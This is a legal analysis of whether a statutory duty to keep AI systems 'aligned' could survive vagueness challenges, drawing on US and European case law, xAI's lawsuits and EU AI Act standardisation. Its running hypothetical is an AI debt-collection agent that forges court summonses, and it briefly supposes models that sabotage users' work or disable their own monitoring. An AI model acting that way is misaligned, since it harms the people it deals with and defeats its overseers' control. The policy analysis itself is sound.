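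Colorado could have pointed to a safeguard in the law. Companies that met its requirements on documentation, disclosure and risk management gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*. A court would assume they had been careful unless the state showed otherwise, so a developer unsure how much care was enough could follow the requirements. xAI also attacked some of these requirements, asking how "high-level" a summary of training data had to be, but that is a much smaller uncertainty than not knowing what care means.

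No judge had to weigh these arguments. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side, and the court agreed the same day. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. The department's complaint relied on equal protection alone, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), so the federal government took no position there on whether the law was too vague.

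Colorado then agreed not to enforce its law for the time being. This was not very surprising, since Weiser had called the statute "really problematic" the year before. The court's order of 27 April, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, stopped enforcement of the duty 18 days after xAI sued, though xAI had not won any legal argument. It barred Weiser from starting even an investigation into violations that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for an injunction. The order also covered any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

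On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which represents xAI in its California case, described the change in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care. From January 2027, developers must instead give business customers technical documentation, and companies that use automated tools in important decisions must notify the people affected. Anyone who receives an unfavorable decision can ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and for a human to review the decision. Before going to court, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

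The lawsuit was still open in mid-November 2026, and the court had not ruled on vagueness or any other substantive issue. The deadline for xAI's next step was also unclear. The order gave the company 28 days after the "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated a deadline of 11 June by counting from the new law, but the Clearinghouse docket shows no motion by then or since. If the 28 days run from the final rules, they had not begun by late October, when the rules were still in draft. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, suggests that the new statute may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, since it drops many of the provisions xAI attacked.

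Businesses still complain about uncertainty. Weiser's department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust to the new law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the department has not defined those words and that the promise does not bind it. A regulator enforcing the example duty would probably make a similar promise and could expect the same objections.

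### California's disclosure law

xAI's other case did produce a decision, though only a provisional one. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve listed topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that the law gave no guidance on which systems and datasets it covered or how much detail was enough, so developers would disclose too much to be safe. The company also claimed that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and violated its freedom of speech.

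Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, for reasons set out in PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI had argued that the law did not define "dataset", but it used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. The list of topics was not exhaustive, but an incomplete list can still give fair warning. Bernal accepted that courts might one day have to decide whether the law covers systems built by other companies, but xAI had not alleged that it ran any, so the question was too abstract to decide.

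Bernal ruled on whether xAI would probably win and did not hold that the law was clear in every respect. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he wrote that the company had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, expected an opinion before the end of the year. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, another supporter, still listed the briefing as ongoing in the summer.

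### The example duty with criminal penalties

If Congress enacted the example duty and made a breach punishable by prison, a developer's lawyers would start with *Connally*, which fits well. "Human intent" could mean the intent of any of several people, much as the "current rate" could mean any of several wages. "Human values" has no clearer boundary than "locality". A court can sometimes clarify loose wording by asking what the legislature meant, but here it would have no good reason to choose one reading over another.

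The prosecution's best answer would be that "aligned" is a technical term. AI companies employ alignment teams and publish alignment research, and Bernal's remark about "dataset" shows how a company's own vocabulary can be used against it. But developers who use the word every day may still disagree about whose intent it refers to and how much deviation it allows. Deciding whether a model is aligned also requires a judgment of degree, unlike identifying a dataset, which is a fairly ordinary object. *Connally* requires a meaning that people know well enough to apply correctly, and "aligned" does not yet have one.

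Congress could add the word "knowingly" to a criminal version of the duty. This would protect a developer that had honestly misjudged its model, and would help the law survive a vagueness challenge from one whose internal tests had shown that the model sabotaged its users' work. It would not help much in a closer case, because a developer cannot know that its model falls short of an undefined threshold. A general criminal duty would probably fail such a challenge. A narrower crime, such as knowingly releasing a model that disables its own monitoring, would have a much better chance of surviving.

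### The example duty with civil penalties

Courts tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is a civil fine, which helps the regulator. The companies that build advanced models also have lawyers and can ask the regulator for guidance. The regulator can narrow the duty before anyone challenges it, for instance by announcing that "human intent" means the user's instructions within the limits of the law. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a federal court hearing a facial challenge to a state law must consider such an interpretation. A federal appeals court was similarly lenient about fair notice for businesses in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a data security case.

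The outcome of a vagueness challenge would depend heavily on the choice of defendant. The developer of the invoice-chasing agent that forged court summonses could hardly claim it had no notice that this was misaligned, even if it could claim that about flattery. Forgery is a crime, and the customer, the developer and the public all wanted the agent not to do it, so every plausible reading of the duty gives the same answer. A regulator that began with such cases would also build up decisions interpreting "aligned", which the term now lacks.

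The regulator would probably lose if it began instead with a chatbot that gave one-sided answers about immigration. A judge would see several defensible readings of "human values" and suspect that officials had chosen the one that suited their politics. The size of the fine could matter too. The judges in *Hoffman Estates* thought that even a $500 fine might call for a fairly strict test because the ordinance resembled a criminal law, and a developer facing a penalty of several hundred million dollars would have a stronger argument for one. The civil version could survive a facial challenge if courts treated it as ordinary business regulation, but the regulator could then safely enforce it only in flagrant cases.

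### Free speech and a model's values

A developer would try to prevent that treatment by arguing that the duty regulates speech. The First Amendment prevents the government from dictating what private speakers say, and a chatbot's output consists mostly of words. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. Courts also apply a stricter vagueness test to laws that regulate speech, so winning the argument about speech would help the developer with both its First Amendment claim and its vagueness claim.

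xAI made this argument against Colorado. It claimed that the state was forcing it to change Grok's answers on racial justice and other contested subjects to suit an official orthodoxy. It quoted *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court warned against letting the government alter private speech to achieve its own idea of a better debate. The complaint also warned that whoever "aligns the dominant models" can quietly alter what people take to be true. xAI presumably had rival companies and state governments in mind, but the point applies with more force to a statute that makes alignment with "human values" compulsory. Somebody in government would have to decide which values a model's answers should reflect.

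The government would reply that it is regulating how a product works. An agent that deletes a customer's files or moves money without permission is not expressing an opinion. In *Hoffman Estates*, the village treated drug literature displayed near a pipe as evidence of what the pipe was for, and the U.S. Supreme Court still held that the ordinance regulated sales and not the literature. Governments may also ban speech that proposes an illegal transaction. A duty to keep models within existing law would raise fewer problems than a duty about values, although it could still raise some if developers suppressed lawful answers to be safe.

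The California case helps the government only in part. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes Bernal's finding that the disclosure law probably compelled only commercial speech, since it gives people information they can use to choose between AI models. Laws that compel only commercial speech face a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state calls these disclosures "classic commercial speech". That reasoning could protect a rule requiring developers to publish test results or safety plans, but it would not easily extend to a rule about what a model tells a user who asks about abortion. Even the protection for disclosure is uncertain while the appeal continues, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine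 other transparency laws, including those already in force.

Courts would also have to decide whose speech a model's output is. A developer does not write each answer and often does not know what the model will say, but it chooses the training data and decides how the model should handle controversial subjects, much as an editor shapes a newspaper without writing every article. The free speech claim is strongest where the model does what its developer wanted. If xAI deliberately trained Grok to answer questions about race in a certain way, an order to change those answers would interfere with the company's own choice. The developer of the invoice agent would have a weaker claim, because it would have to argue that forged summonses it never wanted were its protected message.

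## Legal certainty in European law

In Europe, where the American vagueness doctrine does not apply, a developer could appeal to legal certainty, the principle that legal duties and penalties must be clear and foreseeable. Two courts have shaped this principle. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom as well as every EU member. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, is the final authority on EU law, which would include any EU version of the example duty.

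### What people must be able to foresee

In 1972, *The Sunday Times* planned to publish an article about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe deformities in some 450 British babies. The newspaper intended to argue that Distillers, which sold the drug, had not tested it properly. Hundreds of families were still claiming compensation, and the Attorney-General obtained a court order against publication, arguing that the article would be contempt of court, meaning interference with the course of justice. English judges had developed the law of contempt case by case, without a statute. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict free expression only in ways "prescribed by law", and the newspaper complained that this law was too uncertain to qualify.

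In *The Sunday Times v. The United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that people must have adequate access to the law that applies to them. It also held that the law must be precise enough for them to foresee the consequences of an action "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances", with legal advice if they need it. The court thought complete certainty was unattainable and warned that pursuing it could make the law too rigid to keep up with changing circumstances.

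The British judges had relied on two versions of contempt. The first, which was well established, forbade putting public pressure on a party to a lawsuit. The second forbade the press to prejudge the issues in a pending case, and the newspaper argued that it was new. The Strasbourg judges had "certain doubts" about how precisely English law had formulated the second version, but they rejected the newspaper's argument about clarity because it could still foresee a risk. Its editor had received legal advice that this article differed from earlier ones because it contained evidence about Distillers' liability. The Court ruled for the newspaper on a different ground, finding the ban unnecessary in a democratic society.

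### Why a broad definition passed

The Convention is stricter about punishment. Under Article 7, nobody may be convicted of an act that was not an offence when they committed it. The Court has inferred from this that the law must clearly define an offence, and that judges must not stretch a criminal law to the disadvantage of the accused. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the same principle.

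Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket in the French town of Sens. French law allowed only pharmacists to sell medicinal products, which included any substance "presented for treating or preventing disease". In 1988, local pharmacists had him prosecuted for selling products such as vitamin C, surgical alcohol, hydrogen peroxide and mineral supplements. A court fined him 10,000 francs. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the conviction after examining the packaging of several products. It counted the alcohol as a medicine partly because four small white squares on the label resembled a pharmacist's cross.

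Cantoni argued that nobody could have known in advance which products the definition covered, and French judges had disagreed about this. The appeal court in Douai treated vitamin C as a medicine in April 1987 and reached the opposite conclusion in February 1988. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before the Court did, agreed with Cantoni by fifteen votes to nine.

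In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously ruled against Cantoni. Legislatures often use general categories instead of exhaustive lists, and the French government had pointed out that a list of medicines would need changing almost daily. A general category leaves a "penumbra of doubt" around borderline cases. The Court held that this is acceptable if the law is clear enough in the large majority of cases, since resolving the remaining doubts is the courts' job.

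The judges gave less weight to the split among the lower courts, which had mainly decided questions of fact, such as what impression a package would make on a consumer. They found it decisive that France's highest criminal court had taken a consistent position since at least 1957. In every case it heard about a borderline product, that court had either upheld a ruling that the product was medicinal or overturned a ruling that it was not.

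Cantoni's job also counted against him. The Court expects professionals to take special care in assessing the legal risks of their work, because they are used to proceeding cautiously. A lawyer could have read the earlier judgments and told Cantoni that he ran a real risk of prosecution. The Court would be even less sympathetic to an AI company with its own legal department, but the company's lawyers would need comparable legal sources to advise it.

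### Fines for something no court had ruled on

EU regulators often punish companies with administrative fines, which do not require a criminal conviction. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the Article 49 principle to such fines in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, had served two cartels of companies making heat stabilisers, a group of industrial chemicals. It organised their meetings, collected their sales figures and offered to mediate their disputes. The European Commission fined it only €174,000 for each cartel, though the same law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's turnover.

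EU competition law prohibits anti-competitive "agreements between undertakings" (businesses) and "concerted practices". AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that worked for chemical manufacturers' cartels, argued that only the manufacturers had been parties to them, since it sold no chemicals and had no business of its own to restrict. When AC-Treuhand was working for the cartels, no EU court had ruled on a consultancy in this position. In a 2003 decision about the firm's work for another cartel, the European Commission had accepted that pursuing such a firm was to some extent new.

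The Court upheld the fines. It held that judges may clarify an offence gradually, provided the result was reasonably foreseeable when the company acted. Courts had already interpreted "agreement" and "concerted practice" broadly, and in 1980 the Commission had found that a consultancy broke the law by helping to run a glass cartel. The Court concluded that AC-Treuhand should have expected the same treatment, if necessary after taking legal advice.

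European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) objected that the precedents the Court cited all involved cartel members, and that the judges had reasoned backwards from the need to make the ban effective. Advocate General Wahl, a senior legal adviser to the Court, had also sided with the consultancy in his independent opinion before the ruling. If he read the law that way, it seems harsh to expect a consultancy to have known better. But the 1980 decision was a real warning, and AC-Treuhand knew that its clients were fixing prices.

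An AI regulator could therefore apply a broad duty to a kind of misbehaviour that no court had considered, but it would be in a weaker position than the Commission, which could rely on decades of judgments on "agreement" and "concerted practice". AC-Treuhand also argued that it could not have foreseen more than a symbolic fine, which was all the Commission had imposed in 2003, but the Court refused to consider this argument because the company had raised it too late. The case therefore leaves open whether a company can be fined more than a symbolic amount under a new reading of the law. A developer facing a fine of several hundred million euros under a new reading of "aligned" would raise that question.

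### The British banks and the duty to treat customers fairly

An English case shows how a regulator can enforce very general principles. British banks had sold many payment protection insurance policies, which cover loan repayments if, for example, the borrower cannot work. Tens of thousands of customers complained about how the banks had sold them the policies. The regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had detailed rules on selling insurance as well as eleven broad Principles. One Principle required firms to take their customers' interests into account and "treat them fairly".

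In 2010, the FSA published guidance on handling the complaints and a list of common failings in past sales, each linked to the Principles or other rules. The banks feared they would have to compensate customers even where they had followed every detailed rule. Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis selling* (2011), a note by a set of barristers, put the estimated cost to the industry at between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion.

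In *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011), the banks' trade association made two main arguments. First, it argued that because customers could not sue for a breach of the Principles, a breach could not entitle them to compensation through the complaints system either. It suggested that Parliament had allowed the right to sue to be excluded because statements as general as the Principles were unsuitable for lawsuits. Second, it argued that the detailed rules already spelled out what the Principles required, so a bank that followed the rules should be safe. It also argued that the FSA had sidestepped a special statutory procedure for widespread failures.

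Mr Justice Ouseley rejected all of these arguments. He held that the ban on lawsuits barred only lawsuits. The FSA could already impose financial penalties for breaches of the Principles, so he saw no logic in treating the Principles as too general for complaints. He described them as the "ever present substrata" to which the FSA had added specific rules, and held that following the rules did not excuse a firm from the Principles. The FSA pointed out, for instance, that no specific insurance rule forbade selling a policy to someone the seller knew could never claim on it. New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011) reported that the banks decided not to appeal.

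A legislature could combine the example duty with detailed tests in the same way, so that a developer that trained its model to pass the tests would still be responsible for what the model did afterwards. However, the judgment does not establish that a principle this broad is clear enough to support a penalty. The banks did not pursue the legal certainty argument, and Ouseley decided the case by interpreting the statute. He also observed that some of the Principles restate familiar ideas from the common law. The term "aligned" has no such background.

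### Unclear edges and a missing core

These cases suggest a distinction between legal terms that are unclear only at the edges and terms that have no agreed clear cases. "Medicinal product" is the first kind. An antibiotic is clearly a medicine and a loaf of bread clearly is not, so courts can classify vitamin C by comparing it with such examples. European judges usually tolerate this kind of vagueness, and Germany's Constitutional Court accepted similarly open wording for nuclear safety in its *Kalkar* decision. With the second kind of term, people who disagree about a hard case have no agreed example to compare it with.

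*Hashman and Harrup v. The United Kingdom* (1999) concerned a law with nearly this second defect. Two opponents of fox hunting had blown a horn and shouted to distract a pack of hounds. A court made them pledge £100 to keep the peace and be of good behaviour for a year. They had neither used nor threatened violence, but English law also allowed such orders against behaviour that most citizens would consider "wrong rather than right". The European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that this test was too imprecise to justify restricting free expression. The Court had previously accepted a ban on conduct "likely to cause annoyance", but that ban described the conduct by its effect, whereas the English test did not describe it at all.

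The dissenting judge, András Baka, thought the protesters must have known what they had to stop doing. This is reasonable, since they had set out to disrupt a hunt, but the majority did not accept that it made the order clear.

A duty to keep AI systems "aligned with human intent" probably has some clear applications. The invoice agent that forged court summonses, for instance, acted against human intent on any reading. But the duty leaves a great many other cases unclear. A regulator could clarify them with published guidance and early decisions, as long as these came before the conduct it wanted to punish. The Court of Justice took a single earlier Commission decision into account in AC-Treuhand's case, so a regulator might begin with a reasoned decision and a symbolic fine.

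### Whether "human values" has a core

*Hashman* provides the best argument that it does not. "Human values" refers to what people approve of without describing what a model must do. It is arguably vaguer than the English test, which at least specified whose opinion counted, so someone could have tried to apply it by polling. Legal advice would not help much, because a lawyer could truthfully tell a developer that almost any answer on a moral subject carries some risk under such a law. If foreseeing a risk were always enough, the vaguest laws would be the easiest to defend, so courts must also require a law to describe what it forbids.

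The best argument on the other side comes from an April 2026 judgment against Hungary, which had restricted content that portrayed homosexuality or gender reassignment. *Values of the European Union* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that the judges found a separate breach of Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union for the first time. Article 2 lists the values on which the Union is founded: human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. According to an analysis published by SIEPS, a Swedish research institute, the Court can now find an infringement of Article 2 without relying on other Treaty provisions.

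An AI regulator could argue that if judges can decide whether a national law respects human dignity, they can decide whether a chatbot does. In an EU statute, "human values" could naturally mean the values in Article 2. Judges would have principles to apply, since the Court considers that these values receive "concrete expression in principles containing legally binding obligations", in a passage quoted in *C-769/22*, a note by the law firm Arendt. Some cases would also be easy, since hardly anyone would defend a model that encouraged a child to commit suicide.

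But Hungary is a state that had agreed to the Treaty, and the judgment did not impose a fine. The Court described the breach as "manifest and particularly serious", and Hungary had also broken several more specific laws. Even when Article 2 is applied to states, *L'histoire sans fin des valeurs européennes* (2026), a scholarly article on the judgment, finds "technical uncertainties" in using it as a standard of review. Article 2 also lists the values it covers, whereas the example duty has no such list. A court could read the Article 2 list into the duty, but a developer could not have known beforehand that the court would choose that list over another.

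The term "human values" would probably be too uncertain to support a fine over a contested moral question. A regulator would have a better chance in an extreme case, though *Hashman* suggests that a law that fails to describe what it prohibits may be too uncertain even when the conduct is deliberate. The Hungarian judgment is more useful to a drafter, who could replace "human values" with "the rights in the EU Charter". Developers and regulators would still disagree about when a chatbot's answers violate equality or privacy, but courts have decided many cases about those rights and could use them to resolve such disputes.

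## Giving the duty content through European harmonised standards

Replacing "human values" with the rights in the EU Charter would give judges familiar law to apply, but an engineer would still not know what to build or how to test it. EU product law has supplied such detail through technical standards since 1985. The legislature states an "essential requirement" in general terms, and private standards bodies write a standard that shows manufacturers how to meet it. The AI Act applies this system to high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. If the EU enacted the example duty, it would probably use the same system to define "aligned".

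### From an essential requirement to a technical standard

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". A company that sells software for screening job applications cannot tell from this whether one mistake in twenty is acceptable. The Commission asks standards bodies that the EU recognises to supply the detail. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards institutes such as Germany's DIN. Experts on their joint AI committee, JTC 21, write a draft, and the national institutes collect public comments on the draft and vote on it.

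The European Commission then reviews the finished standard. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that officials use a checklist for this. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

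That publication gives the standard legal force. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers. The same presumption of conformity applies to general-purpose AI models.

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is likely to arrive within a reasonable time. Following these specifications also creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

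The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write common specifications, even though the standards were already late. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance. This may be sensible for accuracy or record-keeping, where the committee has the expertise. For alignment, common specifications would at least have a public body make the contested choices, but that body would face the same scientific uncertainty as the committee.

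### What the presumption does in a dispute

Suppose the EU had enacted the example duty, and the Commission had published a reference to a standard on AI agents that collect debts. The standard requires developers to run an agent through 5,000 simulated cases and correct any unlawful behaviour. The invoice agent passes, and a few months later it starts forging court summonses. The developer can produce the test records, and the authority has to show why they are not enough. Without the standard, the developer would have to explain why its own methods satisfied the law.

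If the authority finds that the developer tested an earlier version of the agent or left out some of the cases, the developer has not followed the standard and cannot rely on the presumption of conformity. The authority might also argue that the standard covers less than the law does. For example, if all the simulated cases involved debtors who replied politely, the standard may not cover how the agent treats people who ignore it.

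Even if the developer followed a standard that covered the point, the authority could still try to prove a breach, because the presumption is rebuttable. Article 79 of the AI Act, which sets out the procedure for dangerous systems, lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard as a possible cause of non-compliance. Article 82 lets an authority order corrective measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. A national government or the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to it.

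Fining the developer would be much harder. A company that followed a standard the Commission had approved could argue that it could not have foreseen a penalty, and the European cases on legal certainty would support it. The EU system therefore gives compliant firms more protection than the British financial rules, under which following every detailed rule did not protect the banks. The authority's realistic remedy would be an order to repair or withdraw the agent, together with a better standard for the future.

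Following a standard is voluntary, but companies have strong reasons to do it. In *European AI Standards*, a study based on interviews with 23 organisations, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) call harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the AI Act. For some regulated products, a manufacturer may assess its own AI system without an outside inspector only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer that preferred its own safety method would have to pay for an inspection and persuade the inspector that the method worked.

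### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note its staff updated in October 2026. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

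The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for how organisations manage their AI work, could cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It decided that it could not, because the standard had a different purpose and a fundamentally different understanding of "risk". Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act.

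In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional. A small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and standards could skip the usual formal vote. The two bodies aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The shortcuts saved time but reduced the consensus-building that is one of the main arguments for using standards bodies.

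The legislature then postponed the duties. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start once standards and other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* (2026) that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, preferred fixed dates because these would be more predictable. The two institutions adopted the amending law in June 2026.

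| AI systems | Original start of the high-risk duties | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow appointment of national authorities. Private standards committees had no formal power over the law's start date, but their lateness helped to delay enforcement by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and by a year for systems in regulated products. The fixed dates limit this influence in future, because the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the legislature postpones them a second time. Without the standards, companies would have to work from the Act's general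 wording and any official guidance.

By early December 2026, one standard, EN 18286, had completed the whole process. It sets out the quality management system that a provider of AI systems needs. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October. According to the parliamentary research note, the other requested standards were still in development that month, including the one on risk management, for which DIN was collecting German comments until 11 November.

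None of this work would help much with the example duty, which applies to models. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Instead, it pointed developers to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

### Whether private bodies may write the detail

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. The case arose from a dispute between an Irish builder and its supplier over crushed rock used under a youth centre in Dublin. The floors had cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that swells, and a harmonised standard covered such material. Although a private organisation writes the standard, the Court saw it as a necessary way of implementing the law,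 within limits set by the essential requirements and under the Commission's supervision.

The Court also held that a presumption of fitness under EU construction law did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock was of acceptable quality under the ordinary law of sale. Similarly, a developer that followed an alignment standard could still lose a contract case against a customer whose business the developer's AI agent had damaged.

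If standards are part of the law, people need to be able to read them. Standards bodies earn money by selling their texts, and DIN charges at least €173.40 even for the draft on AI risk management (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). Two campaigning organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused because of copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. Someone accused of ignoring an alignment standard, or harmed by a model that met it, could therefore insist on seeing the text.

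The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It told the Ombudsman that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, and that the ruling therefore does not require it to disclose them. The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but outsiders may never learn why the committee chose one test over another.

The third case, *Meroni* (1958), is older and raises a more basic objection. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let two private bodies run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment. The Court held that a public authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can strictly review, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. In 2014 the Court was more lenient towards an EU financial agency, partly because legislation set precise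 conditions for the agency's decisions, but CEN and CENELEC are not EU agencies.

Supporters of harmonised standards can reply that the standards are voluntary and that the Commission decides whether to publish references to them. The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, gives this reply some support. In it, Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that AI standards receive "meaningful substantive review" before approval, though she urged the Commission to press for more openness.

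However, the European Commission also maintains that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content, as long as the standards bodies followed the correct procedure and the content fits the law's essential requirements. Checking the content against those requirements is a real constraint when they are fairly definite. If the requirement were only that a model be "aligned with human values", almost any content would fit it, and the Commission would have little to check the standard against. The committee would then be making policy, which *Meroni* forbids. The *James Elliott* reasoning would also be weaker, because it depends on the essential requirements setting real limits.

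### Who would be choosing the values

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, brought the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. It argued that a few large technology companies dominated the AI committee and that the public could not find out whom the experts represented. The Commission answered that technical work needs industry's knowledge. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

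That figure is less reassuring than it seems. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and the complainant had asked for consultants to disclose their clients. The committee's online platform shows only which national institute appointed each expert, so even the Commission cannot look up their other affiliations there. Attendance is also a poor measure of influence, since a company can pay an engineer to work on drafts full-time. The EU gives grants to groups that represent consumers, workers and the environment, but the European Trade Union Confederation's grant averages €366,000 a year and covers its work on all kinds of standards.

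Even a perfectly balanced committee would lack a mandate to decide moral questions. Its members may know how to measure the rate at which a chatbot refuses to discuss assisted dying, but this does not qualify them to decide what the rate should be. Older product standards involve value judgments too, since somebody must decide how much extra a toy should cost to prevent one more injury. But nearly everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, whereas people disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse to joke about religion.

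The usual reply is that standards bodies can standardise the process and leave these choices to others. The draft on risk management does this by describing how a provider should identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and check whether the controls work. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*, the process covers risks to fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but according to DIN's summary, the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

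This avoids having a committee impose its values, but it leaves the choice to the developer. Suppose two companies each sell an agent that sends two million payment demands a year. One company accepts a forged document in every thousand demands, or 2,000 a year, and the other accepts one in a million, or two a year. Both may have followed the process. An authority could argue that the presumption covers only the process, since the standard does not set a level, and that 2,000 forgeries are unacceptable under the law itself, but it would then have to argue about the meaning of an open-ended word.

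A process also involves some value judgments. A test that reports only an average error rate can hide a much higher rate for a minority, and the choice of simulated cases determines which victims the test counts. Still, outsiders can criticise a written test more easily than a developer's unexplained decision.

### What an alignment standard could define

A committee could define some parts of alignment with a user's intent. A standard might require an agent to stop when its user orders it to, use only the accounts it has permission to use, and keep an accurate log of its actions. A laboratory could test a product for these properties, though passing would not prove that the agent behaves the same way outside the laboratory.

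A standard that defined "human values" would be interpreting a legal requirement, which the Commission tells standards bodies to avoid in its checklist. China has a technical standard with numerical pass marks for chatbots' answers, but its government had already chosen the values. EU legislators could also choose the values themselves, for example by prohibiting agents from forging documents or deceiving the people they deal with, and then ask CEN and CENELEC for tests.

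A standard for managing and documenting risk is more feasible, but how much it would help depends on the wording of the duty. If the law required developers to assess the risk of misalignment and take adequate measures, such a standard could cover much of the requirement, and a developer that followed it would be fairly safe legally. If the law kept the example duty and courts read it as a duty of result, the standard would not cover the requirement, because following it could not guarantee the result. The Commission would have good reason to refuse to publish the standard's reference, and developers would have no presumption of conformity.

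## Giving the duty content through a code of practice

For the most capable AI models, the EU uses a code of practice to spell out the law's general requirements. The code describes what a developer should do about misalignment, so it is the best European evidence of how a regulator might handle an alignment duty.

### The duty and the code

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, such a risk is specific to highly capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattacks, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic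 risks". Any duty concerning misalignment comes mainly from that last phrase, which does not specify how thorough the assessment must be or how much risk may remain.

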